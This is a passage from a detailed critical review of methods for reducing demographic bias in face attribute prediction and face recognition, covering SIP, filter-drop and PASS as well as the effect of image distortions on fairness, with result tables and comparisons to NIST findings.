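In the first row, SIP's PSE was 8.61%, 8.99 points below the untouched model's and 21.39 points below the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning did badly because UTKFace has more than twice as many light-skinned faces as dark-skinned ones, and the network learned to favour the larger group.

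In three of the six settings, another method had a smaller gap than SIP. But in the last two rows, SIP made fewer errors on both groups than either filter-drop or the multi-task network, so its larger gap is little reason to prefer them. In the first two rows, however, SIP's error rate on dark-skinned faces was 3.6 and 10.3 points higher than filter-drop's.

These are the error rates for gender prediction on men and women, in percent. The group did not run filter-drop or the multi-task network on CelebA, which has no race labels in their data.

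| Tested on | Model trained on | Untouched | Fine-tuned | Multi-task | Filter-drop | SIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | MORPH | 22.64 / 41.37 | 15.61 / 29.30 | 23.65 / 37.87 | 28.08 / 34.99 | 10.18 / 22.30 |
| UTKFace | LFWA | 18.25 / 51.74 | 15.00 / 31.67 | 24.01 / 38.52 | 29.77 / 33.33 | 11.91 / 23.15 |
| UTKFace | CelebA | 42.96 / 47.32 | 15.14 / 33.44 | 30.86 / 38.08 | 29.12 / 34.93 | 34.70 / 34.98 |
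| MORPH | UTKFace | 41.27 / 19.02 | 5.84 / 28.52 | 10.00 / 22.80 | 8.88 / 21.67 | 14.11 / 3.59 |
| MORPH | LFWA | 53.80 / 20.58 | 8.69 / 18.75 | 9.63 / 23.07 | 9.88 / 20.94 | 15.92 / 4.75 |
| MORPH | CelebA | 66.47 / 31.45 | 7.71 / 22.01 | 8.19 / 24.60 | 9.80 / 26.47 | 19.49 / 3.26 |
| LFWA | UTKFace | 29.88 / 39.39 | 3.99 / 54.18 | 27.46 / 36.70 | 30.16 / 34.05 | 18.12 / 26.58 |
| LFWA | MORPH | 19.12 / 58.50 | 5.50 / 50.42 | 39.67 / 28.74 | 34.43 / 37.32 | 15.95 / 27.33 |
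| LFWA | CelebA | 16.31 / 45.21 | 10.56 / 36.79 | 25.41 / 37.41 | 25.44 / 34.72 | 12.61 / 28.02 |
| CelebA | UTKFace | 42.62 / 42.77 | 28.26 / 11.97 | – | – | 33.90 / 33.92 |
| CelebA | MORPH | 38.67 / 56.47 | 23.85 / 14.26 | – | – | 14.99 / 21.73 |
| CelebA | LFWA | 11.71 / 55.06 | 26.03 / 12.94 | – | – | 11.57 / 23.33 |

SIP had the lowest PSE in every row of both tables, but this is sometimes misleading because other methods made fewer errors on both men and women. The paper cites the third row above as an example of SIP's advantage, with a PSE of 11.80% against 14.37% for filter-drop. In that row, filter-drop made fewer errors than SIP on both groups, and ordinary fine-tuning, with a PSE of 18.33%, made even fewer. On CelebA, fine-tuning the UTKFace model also gave lower error rates than SIP for both groups but a worse PSE.

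The average of the two error rates is a better basis for judging SIP. By that measure, SIP beat fine-tuning in 16 of 18 settings and filter-drop in 14 of 15.

The comparison may be unfair to filter-drop, which suppresses information about one trait, such as ethnicity, while the network predicts another. These tests measure the gap between the classes the model predicts, a gap that filter-drop was not designed to close.

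The intersectional tests are closer to filter-drop's purpose, because they measure race prediction within each gender and gender prediction within each race. The group reused the patterns it had already learned. For the UTKFace gender model on MORPH, PSE was 20.58% with the model untouched, 15.91% after fine-tuning and 8.56% with SIP. But for the MORPH race model on LFWA, SIP did slightly worse than one rival, apparently the multi-task network, scoring 12.06% against 11.94%.

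These scores can hide a high error rate in one group. The published figures for the untouched models show that the intersectional PSE is the average of two scores, such as one for light-skinned and one for dark-skinned people. The MORPH gender model misclassified 54.91% of dark-skinned women in UTKFace and 16.42% of dark-skinned men. The gap among light-skinned people was much smaller, which brought the average down.

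### Would a simpler remedy do as well?

A two-class predictor normally outputs whichever class has a probability above 50%. If a biased race model puts the probability of being light-skinned at 99% for light-skinned faces and 90% for dark-skinned faces, it labels everyone light-skinned. Raising the threshold for that label to 95% would make every answer correct.

SIP might be doing something similar. Setting the tanh function aside, a purely linear classifier gives an image the score *w*·*x* + *b*, and adding a pattern *N* changes it to

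w·(x + N) + b = w·x + (b + w·N)

In a linear model, adding the same pattern *N* to every image shifts every score by *w*·*N*, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. A deep network isn't linear, so the pattern can do more than that.

The error rates show that a fixed change often did correct the model. SIP lowered both error rates in all 12 gender settings and one of the six race settings. Moving a threshold can't do that, because catching more of one class means missing more of the other. In the other five race settings, including the one with the 8.99-point improvement, a new threshold might have done just as well, but the group did not try one.

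They did not try class-balanced fine-tuning either, which would have weighted each subgroup equally, as SIP's loss apparently does. Ordinary fine-tuning lets the larger group dominate, so SIP's advantage may come from the weighting rather than the pattern.

Some evidence suggests that balancing works well with frozen networks. In *Mitigating Biases in Blackbox Feature Extractors for Image Classification Tasks*, Basu, Mallick and Babu (2024) trained classifiers on frozen features to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which the network tended to confuse because of the backgrounds. Balancing the groups raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 38.90% to 83.55%. More elaborate methods were inconsistent, and one that raised worst-group accuracy by 27 points on the birds lowered it by 14 points on CelebA.

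Simple corrections to a model's output have also done well elsewhere. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) covered 11 tasks and more than 11,000 trained models. In every case, adjusting the output of the most accurate model could match the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. This doesn't show that the same would hold in SIP's main tests, where the model has to guess the group a person belongs to, but it makes a threshold test an obvious omission.

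SIP needs labelled images from the dataset the model will be used on, and a new pattern for each combination of model and dataset. Although it leaves the model unchanged, it needs access to the model's gradients, which a company selling a face analysis service may not provide.

### Does it matter which subgroups the method balances?

SIP's main loss balances the classes the model predicts, which may not help if the bias comes from another trait. Alloula and colleagues tested this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, using four datasets of digits, chest X-rays, faces and online comments.

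The researchers built a misleading shortcut into the training data. On CelebA, for example, the task was to detect blond hair, and gender was a strong but unreliable clue. They split people by whether they were smiling, and the clue was right for 95% of one group and 80% of the other. The resulting model could differ in accuracy between smiling and unsmiling people even though smiling did not cause the difference.

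Balancing the visible groups made overall performance on unbiased test data worse in 10 of 16 experiments. It did not close the gap between those groups either. These results are averages over two methods that reweight the training data:

| Groups used for balancing | Worst visible group's accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Visible group | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Class to be predicted | 69.6 | 7.7 |
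| Misleading trait and class | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| All three | 79.2 | 2.0 |

Reweighting helps only if it breaks the link between the misleading trait and the class. The classes in these datasets were already balanced, so reweighting by class left the link intact. The researchers measured how close each grouping could bring the training data to an unbiased mix, and this closeness correlated with test performance at 0.73 to 0.97.

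SIP could run into the same problem. Giving men and women equal weight may correct a gender predictor that favours men, but it doesn't directly reduce its reliance on skin tone. The intersectional scores still improved, perhaps because SIP lowered errors overall. Alloula and colleagues studied only shortcuts of this kind, so class balancing could still help where one class is simply rare.

### Later methods that change the input

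Two methods from 2022 address this weakness by including fairness in the loss. In *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022) train a second network to produce a different change for each image. A third network is trained to detect the person's gender from the frozen model's internal features. The second network is trained to prevent that detection while keeping the frozen model's prediction correct.

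On CelebA, Wang and colleagues' method greatly reduced a score that combines the differences between men's and women's false positive and false negative rates. For predicting blond hair, the score fell from 0.530 to 0.101 and accuracy fell from 95.63% to 94.52%. The researchers couldn't inspect two commercial smile detectors, so they trained the method on substitute models. The score still fell from 0.095 to 0.037 for Alibaba's detector and from 0.104 to 0.039 for Baidu's, which lost almost three percentage points of accuracy. Wang and colleagues call their work the first attempt to make deployed models fairer without changing them, but SIP had appeared a year earlier.

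Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Reprogramming*, keep the single fixed pattern and place it around the border of every image or over a patch of it. They explain that a constant pattern can make a model fairer if it strongly resembles one demographic group. The model then treats everyone as a member of that group, so differences between people's real groups stop affecting the prediction. This works only if the model has never trained on images with the pattern, since it could otherwise learn to ignore it.

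To check the explanation, Vatsa and his colleagues put three of their learned patterns on a black image and ran a gender classifier on it. The classifier gave probabilities of 80% to 92% for "male". The patterns also worked on models trained from a different random starting point, so a new model may not always need a new pattern.

This explanation can't account for SIP's main results, because hiding gender helps a model that predicts hair colour but would ruin one that predicts gender.

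More recent work on frozen models has mostly moved away from pixels. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) found that most fairness methods of this type target models that combine images and text, and work on the text or on the link between the two. *FairSplit* (2026) adds a small trainable layer to the features of large frozen image models. The researchers trained it on one CelebA trait, high cheekbones, then used it to predict a related trait without any gender labels. Every fairness measure improved on all three models, and average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks images, stayed at or above 95% of its ordinary level.

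### Frozen models that match identities

Majumdar and colleagues left face recognition for future work, but Dhar's PASS was designed for it. PASS converts the 512 numbers that a frozen recognition network produces for each face into 256 new ones. Training favours new numbers that identify people and penalises those from which any of several small classifiers can detect gender or skin tone. Like SIP, PASS leaves the original network unchanged, but PASS needs only the network's output.

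PASS removed some of the protected information. A new classifier identified gender correctly 82.06% of the time from the original numbers and 73.65% from the new ones. The effect on verification was less encouraging. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs accepted when the original network was ArcFace, a leading recognition model.

| Comparison | False accept rate | ArcFace | With PASS | Gap before | Gap after |
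|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 0.001% | 92.1 / 90.0 | 90.0 / 88.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Men / women | 0.01% | 96.2 / 94.7 | 94.8 / 92.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Men / women | 0.1% | 96.9 / 95.6 | 95.7 / 94.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Light / dark skin | 0.01% | 95.1 / 93.8 | 92.5 / 91.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Light / dark skin | 0.1% | 97.4 / 96.8 | 94.9 / 94.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Both groups did worse with PASS in every row. Where the gap narrowed, it narrowed only because the better-performing group declined more, and in the second row the gap grew. Removing demographic information from a recognition model may also remove details that help identify people.

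Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, warn that directly minimising disparities encourages levelling down, and recommend reporting the performance of the worst-served group instead. Their method keeps the numbers the recognition network produces for each face and changes how a system interprets the similarity between two faces. The same similarity can mean a likely match in one region of the network's feature space and an unlikely one in another, so a small model estimates the probability of a match from both the similarity and the midpoint between the two faces' numbers. The method needs pairs labelled as the same person or different people, but no demographic labels.

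The results depended on the version of the method and the network. On Racial Faces in the Wild, at a false accept rate of 0.1%, one version raised the overall share of genuine pairs accepted from 61.7% to 64.9% for ArcFace, but lowered it from 49.6% to 46.6% for another network, MagFace. FairCal, an older method that divides faces into clusters and calibrates each separately, did better on both networks, with 65.9% for ArcFace and 52.2% for MagFace.

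## Does a model that is fair on clear photographs stay fair on poor ones?

A model that is fair on clear photographs often becomes unfair on poor ones. In the group's 2021 distortion study, some networks matched men's and women's faces almost equally well on clear photographs, but did much worse on women once the researchers blurred one photograph in each pair. These results concern face verification, whereas filter-drop and SIP dealt with attribute prediction. The researchers did not test a way to fix the problem in this study.

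### How the group degraded the photographs

Majumdar and colleagues tested four pre-trained recognition networks: LightCNN-29, SENet-50, ResNet-50 and ArcFace. The photographs came from MORPH and from MUCT, a smaller collection of controlled images of 131 men and 146 women. The researchers made 12,000 pairs of photographs each for the gender and race comparisons. Half the pairs in each set showed the same person, with 3,000 such pairs per subgroup, and the other half showed different people. They kept the racial mix equal when comparing men with women, and the gender mix equal when comparing races.

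They then degraded one image in each pair, to imitate matching a poor photograph against a good one on file. They used six distortions:

- covering part of the face, such as the eyes, the nose or the area under a protective mask
- Gaussian blur, with a strength (σ) of 2 to 4
- brightness, multiplying every pixel value by up to 3 and cutting it off at the maximum of 255
- Gaussian noise, a random amount added to every pixel
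- salt-and-pepper noise, which turns 3% to 15% of pixels black or white
- low resolution, down to 28 × 28 pixels

The researchers call their measure verification accuracy, but some values are below 4%. A system that rejects 99% of impostors already gets roughly half of all pairs right, so the figure must be the share of genuine pairs the network accepted.

### One threshold or two?

The group reports results at a false accept rate of 1%, but does not say whether that rate applies to each subgroup or to everyone together. Suppose one shared threshold gives an overall rate of 1%, but accepts 0.5% of male impostor pairs and 1.5% of female ones. Women would then face three times the risk of a false match that men do. Separate thresholds would bring both rates to 1%, but the stricter threshold for women would also reject more genuine pairs of women.

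This pattern is realistic. Singh and colleagues cite research in which images of two different women got higher similarity scores than images of two different men, while two images of the same woman got lower scores than two images of the same man. With separate thresholds, the published gaps may therefore be wider than a deployed system's. Deployed systems normally use one threshold for everyone because they usually can't adjust it to the person in the photograph, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to the US standards agency's tests of face recognition.

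It is also unclear whether the group reset the threshold for each distortion. If they did, a falling score means that genuine and impostor pairs became harder to tell apart. If they kept the threshold from the clear photographs, the fall may only mean that all the similarity scores dropped.

### Men and women

The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs accepted on MORPH, for men and then women.

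| Distortion | LightCNN-29 | SENet-50 | ResNet-50 | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 / 99.83 | 97.90 / 91.97 | 98.27 / 93.30 | 99.90 / 99.67 |
| Blur, σ = 4 | 84.70 / 72.27 | 50.57 / 35.57 | 52.27 / 33.77 | 81.07 / 63.53 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 40 | 99.63 / 98.53 | 89.93 / 84.46 | 79.40 / 73.06 | 94.10 / 90.66 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 3% | 99.83 / 98.80 | 92.83 / 82.83 | 94.16 / 83.16 | 71.70 / 55.86 |
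| Salt-and-pepper, 9% | 98.26 / 94.00 | 71.03 / 58.30 | 55.60 / 35.73 | 3.66 / 3.66 |
| 28 × 28 pixels | 98.93 / 95.17 | 65.13 / 44.50 | 63.83 / 45.30 | 9.63 / 13.87 |
| Mask area covered | 95.23 / 82.36 | 68.40 / 54.10 | 66.26 / 37.06 | 91.96 / 69.00 |

Only LightCNN-29 and ArcFace performed nearly equally across demographic groups on clear photographs. Under heavy blur, LightCNN-29's gap grew from 0.17 to 12.43 points. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of that gap is about one point, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Vatsa's group saw a similar pattern under blur on MUCT.

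Results were worse for women than for men in all but two of the paper's tabulated gender comparisons. In both exceptions, ArcFace accepted fewer than 14% of genuine pairs from either group.

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise affects men and women about equally, while salt-and-pepper noise does not. For Gaussian noise, they cite ResNet-50's Degree of Bias (DoB), which rose only from 3.51 to 4.48 at the heaviest level. But it reached 7.64 at the next-heaviest level, where the network accepted 93.60% of men's pairs and 82.80% of women's.

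The gap between men and women is still larger under salt-and-pepper noise than under Gaussian noise when the two are compared at levels that harm men about equally. ResNet-50 accepted 79.40% of men's pairs under the heaviest Gaussian noise and 81.06% with salt-and-pepper noise on 6% of pixels. The gap was 6 points with the Gaussian noise and 18 with the salt-and-pepper noise. LightCNN-29 and SENet-50 show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

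### Light and dark skin

These are the results for light-skinned and then dark-skinned people on MORPH, again in percent.

| Distortion | LightCNN-29 | SENet-50 | ResNet-50 | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 / 100.00 | 98.53 / 99.27 | 98.80 / 99.17 | 99.97 / 99.93 |
| Brightness × 1.5 | 99.63 / 99.83 | 70.77 / 91.93 | 28.03 / 79.30 | 91.93 / 99.40 |
| Brightness × 2 | 87.27 / 96.37 | 26.50 / 38.23 | 2.57 / 3.80 | 43.83 / 85.50 |
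| Eyes covered | 97.80 / 93.26 | 62.50 / 62.13 | 54.03 / 51.96 | 95.20 / 90.03 |
| Nose covered | 94.80 / 85.40 | 77.16 / 55.36 | 67.66 / 69.53 | 90.46 / 80.76 |
| Mask area covered | 93.23 / 91.11 | 78.33 / 64.53 | 49.53 / 66.43 | 87.76 / 85.03 |

On clear photographs, all four networks performed almost equally well for dark-skinned and light-skinned people. When the brightness was doubled, ArcFace accepted 85.50% of genuine pairs of dark-skinned people but only 43.83% of genuine pairs of light-skinned people.

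Much of this probably comes from how the distortion changes pixel values. Doubling the brightness turns every value of 128 or more into 255. Two neighbouring patches of a pale cheek with values of 150 and 200 both become pure white, and no network could recover the lost detail. On darker skin, values of 60 and 90 become 120 and 180, which doubles the contrast.

The study made images brighter but never darker. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that matches can fail when fair skin is over-exposed and when dark skin is under-exposed. A test with darkened images might well have reversed the result, so the group's conclusion that the models are biased against light-skinned people depends partly on which distortions they chose.

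It doesn't fit the group's own occlusion tests either. Covering the eyes made every network less accurate on dark-skinned faces. Covering the nose did the same to three of the four, but ResNet-50 did slightly better. That result also counts against the group's claim that the nose is the most informative region for dark-skinned people. With the mask area covered, SENet-50 did 14 points worse on dark-skinned faces and ResNet-50 did 17 points better.

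### The group's explanation

Majumdar and colleagues argue that distortion shifts a network's strongest responses towards less informative parts of the face, especially for some groups. They overlaid the responses of the last convolutional layer on sample photographs. When they blurred the images, LightCNN-29's strongest responses moved from the nose to the eyes for men, and from the eyes to the mouth for women. The researchers regard the mouth as a poor guide to identity because covering it had little effect on performance in most of the occlusion tests.

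The noise results fit this account. Gaussian noise widened the gap only slightly and moved the responses to the eyes. Salt-and-pepper noise moved them to the eyes for men and to the left side of the forehead for women.

But the evidence is a set of example images, with no count of how often the shift occurs. A strong response in one region also doesn't prove that the match depends on that region. The group could have tested this by covering the mouth in the blurred photographs. If the network had come to rely on the mouth for women, women's results should have fallen more than men's. The account also doesn't explain why blur would move the responses differently for men and women.

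### When a low Degree of Bias means failure

ArcFace's DoB was 11.20 with salt-and-pepper noise on 3% of pixels, 4.67 at 6%, and 0.00, a perfect score, at 9%. But at 9% noise, the network accepted only 3.66% of genuine pairs from each group. Similarly, as images got brighter, ResNet-50's DoB for race fell from 36.25 to 0.87 while acceptance dropped below 4% for both groups.

The gap between two groups is bound to be small when their acceptance rates are near zero. If the two rates average *a*, and *a* is below 50%, the gap can't exceed 2*a*, because neither rate can be negative. At an average of 3.66%, the gap can be at most 7.3 points, which caps DoB at 5.2 under this study's convention.

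The same limit applies near 100%, which makes the clear photographs a weak test of fairness. LightCNN-29 rejected only five of the 6,000 genuine pairs. All five were of women, so its gap of 0.17 points was the largest that five errors could produce. Five errors are too few to show whether the network was biased. The group writes that blur introduces bias into the predictions, but blur may instead have exposed an existing weakness that didn't show on the clear photographs because they were too easy.

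Whether blur makes a network less fair can depend on whether we compare groups by the difference between their error rates or by the ratio. Under the mildest blur, ArcFace rejected 0.30% of men's genuine pairs and 1.93% of women's, a gap of 1.6 percentage points and a ratio of more than six. Under the heaviest blur, it rejected 18.93% of men's and 36.47% of women's, so the gap grew to 17.5 points while the ratio fell below two.

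Joshi, Suau and colleagues independently found the same problem in *Fair SA* (2021). They applied nine distortions to about 20,000 celebrity photographs and tested four recognition networks. When FaceNet had to match each photograph to its own distorted copy, its bias in favour of young people grew as motion blur increased, then shrank. The researchers attribute the later drop to FaceNet's general failure at that level of blur, and recommend judging fairness together with robustness.

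The researchers also confirmed that a network's fairness on clean images is a poor predictor of its fairness on distorted ones. OpenFace was the fairest of the four networks at verification on undistorted photographs, but the least fair when they averaged its results over the distortions. Two networks that treated pale-skinned people fairly on the original photographs disadvantaged them when the exposure changed.

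### Would better images or better training help?

Majumdar and colleagues propose three remedies but don't test them in the study: enhancing poor images before matching, training networks to use more of the face, and combining the match score with a score for image quality. In a later thesis, Majumdar addressed a different obstacle to matching, facial injuries, using a new training loss and a dataset of 150 people photographed with and without injuries.

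Enhancement might help with blur or noise, but it can't restore detail that over-exposure has erased. Quality scores can also mislead, because they can depend on the person as well as the photograph. *Faces or Models?* (2026), a study of age gaps in software that recognizes facial expressions, found that a standard measure of blur partly reflected wrinkles. The researchers therefore left it out when they checked whether image quality explained the gap.

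Image quality explained little of the higher error rate for older faces. Before adjusting for lighting and exposure, the odds of an error were 1.8 to 3.2 times as high for older faces, and afterwards 1.5 to 3.4 times as high. This task differs from verification, but the result shows why researchers should measure the role of image quality rather than assume it.

Training on poor images is closer to the group's second proposal, but the evidence for it is discouraging. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) compared a small recognition network trained on sharp images with versions trained on low-resolution ones. Low-resolution training raised average accuracy. But on Racial Faces in the Wild, African faces had the highest false match rate at every resolution, and the rate for Caucasian faces was far below average. Low-resolution training made the rates more equal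 at some resolutions and less equal at others.

### Faults that look like demographic bias

The group's 2022 study of face detection shows that other factors can easily be mistaken for bias. Mittal and colleagues tested four detectors on 288 faces, and all four detected men's faces less often than women's, the reverse of the pattern in verification. MTCNN, one of the older detectors, found 85.47% of the women and 72.78% of the men.

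Some of that gap came from the scoring. The researchers counted a face as found only if the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. If a detector draws a tight box inside a loose one and fills 45% of it, the face counts as missed. When Mittal and colleagues inspected the results, they found that two of the detectors had located faces well but drawn tighter boxes than the annotators. This particularly lowered the score for men, some of whose faces appeared small in the images.

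Pose also affected detection. At a stricter overlap of 0.6, MTCNN found 65.85% of frontal faces and 36.00% of profiles. The group warns that the effects of lighting, pose and face size may be mistaken for gender bias. They did not compare men and women in similar poses and lighting, though, so the study doesn't show how much of the gender gap would remain if those conditions were matched.

Further training raised MTCNN's accuracy at this overlap from 70.94% to 94.87% for women and from 56.21% to 77.51% for men, so the gap grew from 14.7 to 17.4 points. Balancing the training images by gender barely changed this.

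### Wrong matches on good photographs

The distortion study measures how often a system fails to recognise someone, not how often it mistakes one person for another (a false match). NIST's tests suggest that false match rates differ much more between groups than rates of failed recognition do, and that poor photography is not the main cause of the difference. NIST's 2025 guide reports that leading algorithms are very accurate and increasingly tolerate poor images, but generally still make more false matches for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the old and the very young.

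In one example from the guide, searches for people who were not in a database of about 350,000 wrongly returned a match about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. The photographs were high-quality, like those on visas. The database had 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which made false matches more likely but explains only a small part of the difference. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so such large gaps are avoidable.

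NIST attributes these differences mainly to training data that lacks diversity and to training that does not aim for equal false match rates. Poor photographs may widen or narrow the differences, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says that researchers have not fully established the pattern. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on the agency's tests, Grother (2026) adds that comparing very small images can itself produce false matches. A threshold that is safe for clear photographs may therefore let more impostors through on poor ones.

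The group's study also used a lenient threshold, set at a 1% false match rate. NIST compares false match rates between groups at an overall rate of 3 in 100,000, which is more than 300 times stricter. A stricter threshold rejects more genuine pairs, so milder blur might be enough to create a gap between groups.

NIST advises operators to set the threshold according to the group with the most false matches. This protects that group, but the system then rejects more genuine matches for everyone, and the increase would probably be larger for people whose photographs are often badly exposed.
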